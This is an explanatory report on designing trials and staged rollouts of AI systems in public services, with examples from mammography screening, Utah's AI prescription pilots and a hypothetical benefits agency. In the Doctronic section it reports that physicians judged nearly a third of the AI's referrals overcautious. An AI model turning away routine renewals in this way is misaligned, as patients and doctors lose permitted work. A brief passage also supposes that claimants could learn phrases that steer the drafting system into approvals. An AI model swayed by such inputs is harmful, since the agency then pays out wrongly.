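A four-office pilot, with two offices in each group, could detect only a very large effect. The formula understates the smallest effect the pilot could detect, because two offices per group are too few to estimate how much offices normally differ. With the usual statistical correction, that effect is about 1.4 standard deviations, or 35 minutes a claim. The most enthusiastic offices in the earlier example saved ten minutes. The pilot would usually miss a saving of that size, and the agency might wrongly conclude that the system does not work.

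Studying more caseworkers in each office would hardly help, because the differences between offices would remain. Even with thousands of caseworkers in each of the four offices, the uncorrected formula would give a smallest detectable effect of 0.63 standard deviations. It is much better to include more offices and, if data are expensive to collect, to study fewer people in each.

The agency can also make the trial more precise by using records from before it starts. If an office's earlier times correlate at 0.7 with its later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² = 0.49), so the agency would need roughly half as many offices for the same precision. Neither the Department for Business and Trade nor the Department for Work and Pensions had such a baseline for Copilot. An agency that already logs every claim can get one with little extra work.

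The formula is for testing whether the effect differs from zero, but the agency's threshold is five minutes. With 28 offices in each group, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.4 minutes. If the system saved 3.6 minutes, the agency would probably learn that it saves time, but not whether it saves enough. A much larger trial could answer that question, but it might not be worth the cost, because a wrong decision loses the agency little when the true saving is close to the threshold.

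### Randomising offices and staggering the rollout

The agency could avoid the design effect by randomly assigning individual caseworkers within each office. Differences between offices would then largely cancel out, and 784 caseworkers, about as many as work in 16 offices, would be enough. But caseworkers in the same office talk to each other, which could blur the comparison. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 61 per cent of Copilot users learned about it from colleagues, and one user said that having Copilot meant asking other people for help less often. If caseworkers with AI drafts help those without, both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks. Waiting times also depend on the whole office's work, so the agency could not neatly separate them by group.

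Randomising whole offices solves both problems but requires a larger trial. The agency could equip 28 offices, leave 28 as they are, and compare waits, errors and appeals across all the caseworkers in each group, including those who never open a draft. Leaving out the non-users would bias the comparison, because people who choose to use the software differ from people who do not.

Managers may object to leaving offices without a system that everyone expects to work. A staggered rollout in random order largely answers this objection, because few agencies can train 10,000 caseworkers at once and most offices have to wait anyway. An agency with 200 offices could equip 40 every three months and draw lots for the order. In the first quarter it would compare 40 equipped offices with 160 others, in the second 80 with 120, and so on until the last group joined a year after the first. HMRC's plan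 to grow from 32,000 licences to 50,000 would allow a draw of this kind.

The evaluators have to compare offices with and without the system in the same month. Equipped offices become more common as the year goes on, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the system with any general improvement. They should also assign each appeal to the date of the original decision, because an office may have the system by the time an appeal succeeds even though a caseworker refused the claim without it.

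A staggered rollout is less suited to measuring effects that build up slowly. If caseworkers lose the ability to judge a claim unaided after two years of using AI drafts, no offices without the tool will be left by then for comparison. The design also makes it easy to continue the rollout. Unless the agency is willing to stop after the first 40 offices, it will be using the random order to measure the effect of a decision it has already made.

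### Non-inferiority and the MASAI trial

AI systems are often promoted as a way to save labour without making decisions worse. A non-inferiority trial can test the claim about decisions. It shows whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

Under its decision rule, the agency will accept a rise of at most one percentage point in its error rate. If the trial finds a rise of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.8, the system passes. If the interval instead runs from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 1.5, the system fails, even though the difference is not statistically significant. A small trial can easily find "no significant difference" when the new system is harmful, so the agency should never treat that result as proof of safety.

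The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. On a million claims a year, a margin of one percentage point allows 10,000 more wrong decisions. The agency should publish that number alongside the saving it hopes for. It should also check that caseworkers use the system, because if most of them ignore the drafts, the two groups will look alike, which helps a bad system pass.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is a good example. In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

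*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set the margin at 20 per cent.

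There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening was non-inferior because the upper end of the interval was below the limit of 1.20. It also found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent in the other group, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. An earlier analysis had found that AI support cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

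The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc and ecancer both reported a 12 per cent reduction. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. Even without a reduction, the saving in radiologists' time is enough reason for a health service to adopt AI if screening misses no more cancers than before, within a margin the service accepts.

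Several choices made the result useful for this decision. The researchers compared Swedish clinics' existing practice with radiologists using the AI system, rather than with the software alone. They measured missed cancers, which matter directly to patients. They ran the trial inside the normal screening programme, so the participants resembled the women a wider rollout would reach. They also registered the trial publicly, and the Swedish government, the country's regional cancer centres and a cancer charity funded it.

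The trial was limited to one country and did not show whether fewer women die. The final results appeared nearly five years after the first woman joined, by which time a health service might be considering different software. The researchers partly made up for the delay by publishing interim safety results in 2023, but those could not include the full count of interval cancers.

The benefits agency could copy much of this design by randomising claims, as MASAI randomised women, and having the same caseworkers decide some with an AI draft and some without. The design would suit a test of accuracy better than a test of waiting times, since caseworkers might carry habits over from one kind of claim to the other.

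Missed errors would be harder to find than missed cancers. A cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, whereas a wrongful refusal may never be discovered unless the claimant appeals. A fluent refusal letter drafted by AI might even persuade more claimants not to appeal. The agency should therefore take a random sample of cases from both groups and have experienced caseworkers decide them again, without knowing the original decision or whether AI had drafted it.

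## Predicting how the effect changes at full scale

A fair trial with good measures shows the benefits agency what the AI system did in the trial offices. Suppose 28 randomly chosen offices save six minutes a claim compared with 28 others. That saving could change if all 200 offices used the system, because the supplier would have to train 10,000 caseworkers instead of 1,400, the same tribunals would hear appeals from every office, and claimants would learn how to write for the software.

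Researchers call it a voltage drop when a programme's benefit, or its benefit relative to cost, falls between a pilot and full scale. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) models the problem by comparing the benefit minus cost per person in the original study with that in the whole population. List later condensed the causes into five: false positives, unrepresentative people, unrepresentative situations, spillovers and rising costs.

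### False positives

In the 1980s, American schools began teaching children to refuse drugs through Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.). A study of about 1,800 pupils in Honolulu found signs that it worked. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Will It Scale?*, the researchers estimated a 2 per cent chance of a false positive. The government expanded the programme, and List put the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars in a University of Chicago interview. Later studies found that the programme did not work.

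It is tempting to conclude that D.A.R.E. had a 98 per cent chance of working. But 2 per cent is the chance that a useless programme would pass the test. How far to trust a programme that has passed also depends on how many useless programmes people try. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore use the post-study probability, which is the probability that a statistically significant finding is true:

Post-study probability = (power × prior) ÷ [power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

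The prior is the probability that the programme works, as judged before the study. Power is the chance that the study detects a real effect.

Suppose public bodies pilot 1,000 new tools, of which 100 work (a prior of 0.1). Pilots with power of 0.8 detect 80 of the 100. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 45 of the 900 useless tools also pass. A tool with one positive pilot therefore has a 0.64 probability of working (80 ÷ 125). If all 125 go through a second, independent pilot, 64 of the good tools and about two of the useless ones pass again, so a tool that passes both pilots has a 0.97 probability of working. For a tool that fails the second pilot, the probability falls to 0.27.

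Small pilots are much less informative. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the tool works by the pilot's power divided by its false-positive rate. That ratio is 16 in this example but only four for a pilot with power of 0.2. One positive result from the smaller pilot therefore gives a probability of 0.31 that the tool works, and it takes four in a row to reach 0.97.

The results also have to be independent, and the agency has to see all of them. A supplier that runs ten pilots of a useless product has a 40 per cent chance of at least one positive result. If it shows the agency only its best pilot, the post-study probability is about 0.22. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues similarly argue that the more scientists compete to find an effective programme, the more the winning result will tend to overstate the truth.

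One proposal is for governments to adopt a policy only when its post-study probability is at least 0.95. Its proponents admit the number is somewhat ad hoc, but they expect the rule to create demand for replications, which would give researchers a reason to choose more typical participants.

The proposal usefully discourages agencies from adopting programmes on the strength of one study, but its probability threshold of 0.95 is hard to defend as a general rule. An agency should adopt a system when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so 0.95 is right only if a useless system would lose 19 times as much as a good one would gain. In the earlier example, the agency stood to gain £10 million or lose £6 million, so it should adopt at any probability above 0.375. At 0.64, adoption has an expected value of £4.24 million. Waiting for another pilot with power of 0.8 raises this to about £5.01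 million, so the pilot is worth running if it costs less than about £770,000, including the cost of delay.

The threshold is also easy to reach from an optimistic prior. If the agency started from 0.6, as in that example, a single positive pilot would raise its estimate to 0.96. The formula also gives only the probability that the effect is real, not whether the effect is large enough to pay for the system or will be the same in other offices.

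### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence on how much published results exaggerate effects comes from studies of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler form. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States.

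The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap, or roughly five points, to selective publication, which small samples made worse. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of about six points or more, so a nudge with a true effect of two points would usually reach statistical significance only when chance inflated the measured effect. Journals then published these inflated results. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the kinds of nudge tested.

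The comparison does not follow the same nudges from small trials to large ones, so it cannot measure how much an effect shrinks as a programme grows. It does suggest that much of what looks like a voltage drop is an error in the original estimate, which better training or stricter supervision cannot fix. The nudge units' average effect of 1.4 points was still clearly above zero, and an effect of that size can be well worth having if a letter costs almost nothing.

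The benefits agency should discount published and supplier-provided results before planning its own trial. If the supplier's brochure reports savings of 15 minutes a claim, a trial designed to detect that saving will probably be far too small.

### Delivery by an NGO and by a government

A finding can also hold for the people in a study but not for the wider population. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later study of a broader population found no effect. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a likely explanation, that the early researchers had sought out adolescent women. Researchers can end up with such a sample without intending to favour the programme, because people who expect to benefit are cheaper to recruit. The sites used to study Opower's electricity letters and to run China's policy experiments were similarly unrepresentative.

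Sometimes the participants in a pilot are typical, but the programme changes when it expands. A large experiment in Tennessee, Project STAR, found that smaller classes helped pupils. The state then gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes, but the districts mostly did not use it for that. The average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not improve. Because class sizes barely changed, the scores are almost no evidence about whether small classes work.

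*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how much delivery matters. Earlier trials run by NGOs had found that extra teachers on short-term contracts raised test scores, partly, it seemed, because schools could decline to renew the contract of a teacher who performed badly. Kenya's government planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers. The study randomly assigned 192 schools across all eight provinces to three groups of 64. World Vision, an international NGO, managed the extra teachers in one group, the government managed them in another, and the third group got no extra teachers.

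Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the NGO's schools, but the effect was close to zero in the government's schools. The contracts were identical on paper, and differences in the teachers' qualifications and experience explained little of the gap. The government monitored its schools less and paid its teachers later. The teachers' union also fought the national scheme, and many contract teachers came to expect permanent jobs, which weakened the incentive the contract was supposed to create.

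The experiment does not fully separate the effect of government management from the effect of scale. Both groups had 64 schools, but the government was hiring thousands of other contract teachers at the same time, and the union had much more reason to oppose 18,000 contracts than 64. But this hardly matters to a minister, because a national scheme would have had both problems.

If the benefits agency's own IT department and trainers would run the system after the main trial, they should therefore run it during the trial too. If the supplier's engineers fix every fault within an hour during the trial, but the agency's helpdesk would take three days, the agency is testing a different service from the one it would buy.

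### No Lean Season

No Lean Season is a rare example of a programme that the organisation running it tested again at larger scale, then acted on a bad result. In rural Bangladesh, many families go hungry between planting and harvest, when there is little work. In a trial that began in 2008, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak offered households about $8.50, roughly the price of a bus ticket, if someone went to look for work in a city. Migration rose by 22 percentage points, and the families of those who left ate better.

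Evidence Action, an American NGO, turned the idea into a programme that offered loans for the journey, then took part in an RCT of the programme at scale. The trial found no evidence that the larger programme had increased migration or improved families' incomes. Mother Jones' *Most Studies of Social Interventions Are Pretty Worthless* (2018) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who called the results "disappointing". Evidence Action stopped seeking new money for the programme and closed it in 2019, partly because of these results and partly because it had broken with the local partner that delivered the loans.

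In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues later traced the failure largely to the loan officers, who tended to lend to people likely to migrate anyway. These borrowers suited officers who had to place and collect loans, but lending to them did little to change who migrated. In the small trial, researchers had controlled who received the offer.

A benefits agency could easily create the same problem by telling office managers to have caseworkers use AI drafts on 70 per cent of claims. Offices would probably meet the target with simple claims, where a draft saves the least time. The agency would then record high use but no fall in waiting times.

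Evidence Action's decision also depended on having a comparison group at scale. Without one, it would have seen thousands of borrowers leave for the city and come home with wages, which would have seemed a good reason to expand.

### Spillovers and rising costs

Spillovers are effects on people other than those who receive the programme, and they can cancel a benefit that a small trial measured correctly. When Uber gave a small group of riders in Seattle a $5 coupon, they took enough extra rides to pay for the discount. When it gave coupons to many more riders, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell. This did not happen in the original experiment because a few hundred riders could not use up the city's supply of drivers.

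At the benefits agency, appeal hearings might be the scarce resource. If the AI system doubled appeals in 28 offices, the tribunals might handle them with a little overtime, but if it did so in 200 offices, claimants everywhere would wait longer for a hearing, including those whose claims were processed without AI.

Costs can rise for a similar reason. When California cut class sizes statewide, it had to hire so many teachers at once that it took on people with less experience and without full certification. The effect was much smaller than in Tennessee. List hired 30 teachers for a preschool he helped to found in Chicago Heights, a poor community outside Chicago, in the way the local district would have. He admits that a programme needing 30,000 would have to pay much more or accept weaker teachers.

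Planners often miss this because they look at average costs. Bourne (2022), in *Why a Little Success Can Fail to Work on a Grand Scale*, gives an example from List's time at Lyft. Facebook adverts seemed cheaper per driver recruited than Google's, but Google's were significantly cheaper for the most recent recruits. The agency should likewise estimate the cost of supporting the last 40 offices, which may be remote or short of staff, instead of multiplying the cost of the first 40 by five.

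Effects can also grow with scale, as a telephone becomes more useful when more people have one. In a preschool trial that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe, children without a place could gain more than half a standard deviation in cognitive test scores from having neighbours who attended. The control group was benefiting from the programme, so the trial understated its effect. Costs can fall too, as when a behaviour programme for American schools became cheaper per school as states built up their own trainers. Because changes that improve results at scale may offset those that worsen them, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that it is impossible to predict from theory alone whether a programme will do better or worse at scale.

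The benefits agency might see some of these gains. It would pay less per licence for 200 offices than for 28, and with a million claims a year it would find rare faults in the drafts much sooner.

### How often effects shrink

List (2026) writes in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* that between 50 and 90 per cent of results, in fields from software to medicine and education, lose voltage at scale, meaning that the effect shrinks. He later gives the same range for the size of the drop, which is a very different claim. Most programmes would still be worth adopting if 90 per cent of them lost a tenth of their effect, but few would be if a typical programme lost 90 per cent of its effect.

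List cites his own 2022 book, *The Voltage Effect*, for both. The original source is probably a report by Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews evaluations, because its range and its fields match. The report gives these figures:

| Field | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Trials at Google and Microsoft that found no significant effect | 80–90% |
| Medicine | Positive early results that later, more definitive trials overturned | 50–80% |
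| Education | Interventions in federally commissioned trials with weak or no effects | Close to 90% |
| Employment and training | Interventions in federally commissioned trials with weak or no effects | About 75% |

None of these figures measures how far an effect falls. Only the medical figure follows findings from an early study to a later one. The others count how often a rigorous trial finds little or nothing, whether or not an earlier pilot had looked promising. They include cases like a new button that does nothing for Google's users, where there was never an effect to lose.

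The range is therefore poor evidence about voltage drops, in either of List's senses, but it is more useful as a guide to the prior probability that an idea works. If one idea in ten works, trials with power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent will find an effect 12.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the record in education. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?* quotes a similar estimate from 2008, that perhaps 75 per cent or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes have small or no effects. Office software may do better than social programmes, but an agency should have a reason for setting its prior at 0.6.

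The sociologist Peter Rossi's even gloomier "iron law", set out in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), holds that the expected effect of a large social programme is zero. He exempted small demonstrations and programmes run by their designers, a distinction roughly like that between a pilot and a full-scale programme. He also acknowledged that the law was "not entirely rigid".

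In McKinsey's *Does your idea have the 'voltage' to scale?*, List suggests that most failures are false positives, saying that over half of the ideas governments try to expand never worked in the first place. He gives no source there, but the nudge trials are consistent with his claim. If he is right, replication would prevent more failures than better delivery.

Collins (2023), in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, accepts most of List's practical advice but questions the evidence for it. List is known for insisting on experiments, yet his general claims about scaling rest largely on his own experience and on anecdotes. For example, he attributes the collapse of Jamie's Italian, a British restaurant chain that had grown to 42 branches, to its founder, Jamie Oliver, being stretched too thin. That may be true, but restaurant chains fail for many reasons, and no experiment can test his explanation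 of this failure. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues concede that researchers know little about how much each cause of change at scale matters in practice.

Sanders and Hirneis (2025) argue in *Turning research evidence into real-world impact is nobody's job* that successful trials often go no further because evaluators, consultants and officials all move on to other work. They spent about £30,000 on spreading three interventions themselves, with mixed results. A booklet about university bursaries reached every sixth form college in the UK, but a feedback scheme for social workers in Wales failed for lack of demand. They measured how far the interventions spread, but give no evidence on whether the effects persisted as they spread.

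The five causes are best used as a checklist. Evaluators cannot yet use them to calculate how much to discount a pilot's result.

### Testing the constraints in the first trial

Researchers usually test a programme under good conditions and ask about scale only if it works. List proposes an alternative, "Option C", in which they ask at the start what would make the programme fail at scale and build those constraints into the first trial. VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025) describes the simplest form of this approach, in which researchers test a scalable version of the programme alongside the best version and a comparison group.

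List (2026) sets out three stages for early childhood programmes. Researchers first test the programme with average staff, automatic enrolment and market wages, and find out which parts matter. The government then offers it only to those for whom the benefit exceeds the cost. Finally, if the tests show that quality falls with scale, the government spends money on training, simpler materials or better pay before expanding.

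His model shows why moderate problems can together greatly reduce a programme's return. Early skills help children to learn later ones, so a 30 per cent fall in the quality of teaching reduces the programme's benefit by about 45 per cent (0.7^1.7 ≈ 0.55). List says that a pilot would then overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.1, but his formula gives 1.8. If the cost per child also rises by half, a programme that returned $8 for every dollar in the pilot would return about $2.90 at scale, which would still be a good investment.

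The benefits agency could apply Option C by dividing 84 offices at random into three groups of 28:

- one group gets the system with the supplier's engineers on call and two days of training;
- one group gets it with the helpdesk and the one-hour online course that the agency could afford for all 200 offices;
- one group carries on without it.

If the system saves enough time with ordinary support, the agency can buy it. If it works only with the supplier's help, the agency can work out what it would cost to provide that help everywhere. If it fails in both groups, the agency should refuse it. Getting this extra information requires 28 more offices. Splitting the original 28 equipped offices into two groups of 14 would avoid adding offices, but the trial could then reliably detect only differences of about seven minutes or more between the groups.

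An agency that can afford only one version should usually test the one with ordinary support, since that is what it would buy. A failure would be harder to interpret, though, because the agency would not know whether the drafts were poor or caseworkers had never learned to use them, and it might reject a good product.

A system that is not worth buying for every office may still be worth buying for those that volunteer, even though volunteers are a misleading sample for a national decision. In the earlier example of volunteer offices, the system saved an average of 3.6 minutes a claim but cost the equivalent of five minutes, so equipping all 200 offices would waste about 23,000 hours of staff time a year. The 28 volunteer offices saved 7.7 minutes a claim. If the agency equipped only those offices, and paid per claim, it would gain about 6,300 hours a year.

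Spillovers are harder to reproduce. Pilot offices scattered across the country won't congest the tribunals, however realistic their training. To measure congestion, the agency would have to equip every office in some tribunals' areas and none in others, then compare the areas. This leaves far fewer independent units, which makes the trial less precise, so it is worth doing only if the agency has a specific reason to fear congestion.

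Issues in Science and Technology acknowledges that Option C trials cost more than ordinary ones, and that policymakers may react by giving the work to famous institutions. In procurement, the equivalent risk is that only the largest suppliers could support a trial in 56 offices. The extra cost is easiest to justify when a mistaken roll-out would be very expensive or hard to reverse. A small trial followed by careful measurement during the roll-out may be enough for a cheap tool that the agency could switch off in a day.

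Choosing which constraints to test takes some imagination. Fatchen, List and Pagnotta, in *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, used AI to suggest possible constraints for an early education programme. This is an easy way to lengthen the list, but caseworkers and helpdesk staff would probably know which constraints are serious.

### What changes as an AI system spreads

AI systems are unusual in that copying the software costs little and the thousandth copy works as well as the first. A preschool programme has to find more good teachers as it expands, whereas an agency can give every office the same model. But the agency cannot as easily reproduce the people around the model, and their behaviour changes over time.

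Caseworkers who check AI drafts may become less attentive as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming tool let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have been supervising differently rather than less. However, a programmer can usually see when code fails, whereas a caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake.

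People may also lose the skill that makes their checks worthwhile. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall is large enough to take seriously, although this was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of it.

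Better models should reduce errors, but they may also make people check less. The share of wrong decisions is roughly the share of wrong drafts multiplied by the share of those errors that caseworkers miss. The table uses invented numbers and the agency's limit of 6 per cent.

| | Wrong drafts | Errors that caseworkers miss | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
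| A year later, same model | 12% | 55% | 6.6% |
| Better model, same attention | 8% | 55% | 4.4% |
| Better model, less attention | 8% | 80% | 6.4% |

A short trial would measure only the top row. The agency could learn about the other rows by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to caseworkers' queues each month and recording how many they catch. A second person would have to stop any drafts the caseworkers missed before they reached a claimant.

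The most predictable problem at full scale is probably that users get less support than they did in the pilot. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on an AI system that warned clinicians about possible mistakes at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. But at first, clinicians with the system left serious warnings unresolved about as often as the others would have. The difference appeared after the clinics added coaching by colleagues and feedback on how each clinician was responding to the warnings. An agency that bought similar software without the coaching might get very little from it.

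The people an institution serves also adapt to new technology. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on an online market for freelance work. Before language models, a carefully tailored application was a sign of an able and interested worker, and employers took it into account. Once anyone could generate one, it became a much weaker signal. Using a model, they estimate that without such signals, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. A few applicants with an AI tool would have gained an advantage, but it would have disappeared once everyone had the tool.

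Claimants could have a similar effect on the benefits agency. If advice websites publish the phrases that lead the system to draft an approval, claimants will start using them whether or not they are accurate. Few people would bother to work out those phrases during a trial of 28 offices. The agency should therefore expect accuracy to fall below the level it measured in the trial, and should keep checking a random sample of claims after the roll-out.

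A disappointing trial can also go out of date as the models improve. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an American group that evaluates AI, ran an RCT in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish a task with AI tools. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the original group who took part again were about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers would no longer submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

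The benefits agency will find it harder to repeat its trial, since caseworkers who have relied on drafts for two years may refuse to work without them. The agency could keep a small, rotating set of offices off the system for a few weeks at a time. It would then have a current comparison whenever the supplier changed the model, and its caseworkers would get some practice at judging claims without drafts.

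## Setting the stages of an AI trial and the number of cases each needs

The 28 trial offices with the AI system decide 140,000 claims a year. If they all started using it on the same day and it had a serious fault, thousands of claimants could lose money before a tribunal heard the first appeal. A staged trial limits this risk by expanding in stages, each depending on evidence from the one before. The stages differ mainly in when a person checks the AI's work.

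### Four stages of supervision

| Stage | What happens to a claim | Question the stage can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A caseworker decides as usual and never sees the AI draft | How often is the AI system wrong on its own? |
| Approval of every output | A caseworker checks each draft before it takes effect | How often are caseworkers wrong when they work from a draft? |
| Review afterwards | The draft takes effect, and a caseworker checks it within days | What happens to claimants when nobody steps in first? |
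| Sampled review | Most drafts take effect unchecked, and a caseworker reviews some of them | Has the error rate changed? |

In shadow mode, a wrong draft harms nobody. Caseworkers and the AI system also decide the same claims, so neither can look better by getting easier ones. But shadow mode cannot show whether caseworkers would trust the drafts too much, and it is awkward for a system that interviews people, because each claimant would have to answer two sets of questions.

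Reviewing decisions after they take effect is acceptable only if the reviewer can still undo a mistake before it does lasting harm. The agency can restore a wrongly refused benefit within a week, which is soon enough for many claimants but not for one whose rent is due before then. The deadline for review should therefore depend on how quickly a mistake does damage.

A draft law that Utah published in November 2026 draws similar lines for medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes: assistive systems, which take no clinical action until a clinician decides; directive systems, which act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action; and autonomous systems, which work without "meaningful review". The draft defines meaningful review as a clinician's evaluation of the particular output before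 it reaches the patient, so even a careful review afterwards does not count.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has already written stages like these into agreements with companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the relevant regulator agrees. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes a cream or gel from a short list.

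In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to move on only when physicians and the AI agree in at least 95 per cent of cases and the system has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the system turn a patient away, for example because she is pregnant or under 18. The final stage in this account is a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent.

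The stopping terms are fairly strong. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. Any of these pauses unsupervised prescribing and puts physicians back in charge of every case. A missed benchmark keeps the pilot at its current stage, and the state may end the agreement at any time for any reason. An agency that copied these terms should also specify in writing when a pause can end, because after a few weeks without incident everyone involved will want to start again.

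Utah's earlier pilot, with Doctronic, covers prescription renewals for chronic conditions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. Physicians review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The draft lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not specify how often they must agree for the results to be good enough.

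In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

Results from the first five months followed in May. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who judged 31 per cent of these referrals overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's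 own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

Agreement of 91 per cent would fall short of the 95 per cent required of Nolla. If overcautious referrals also count as disagreements, overall agreement drops to about 85 per cent (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). But two physicians would not always agree with each other either, and the published figures do not show how often they would. Nolla's first stage could supply that baseline if the state records the two physicians' decisions separately. If they agreed in only 93 per cent of cases, a 95 per cent standard for the AI would be hard to justify.

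Putting safety checks first also delays evidence of benefit. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases (the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). While physicians check everything, the software can hardly save them much time. Doctronic's 12-month term also began when the parties signed in October 2025, though the service launched only in January. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, sensibly starts the term when patients can use the product. Even so, a slow pilot could spend its whole term on safety checks and leave the state unable to judge whether the technology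 is worth having.

The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) from Public Citizen, an American consumer group, raises the opposite worry, that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Whether episodic review is reckless depends on how much the early cases can prove.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose reviewers check n cases and find no errors. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If errors occur independently, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result fails to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

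(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

This is the rule of three. The last column below applies each rate to the agency's million claims a year.

| Cases checked, with no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out | Wrong decisions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
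| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Nolla's first 100 patients can therefore rule out only error rates above 3 per cent, and its first 500 only rates above 0.6 per cent. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI invented no medical facts. That result is compatible with a true rate of one such error in every 170 consultations. Nolla plans to enrol only 30 people in a study it has registered, *AI Medical Interviewing and Diagnostic System Performance Evaluation*.

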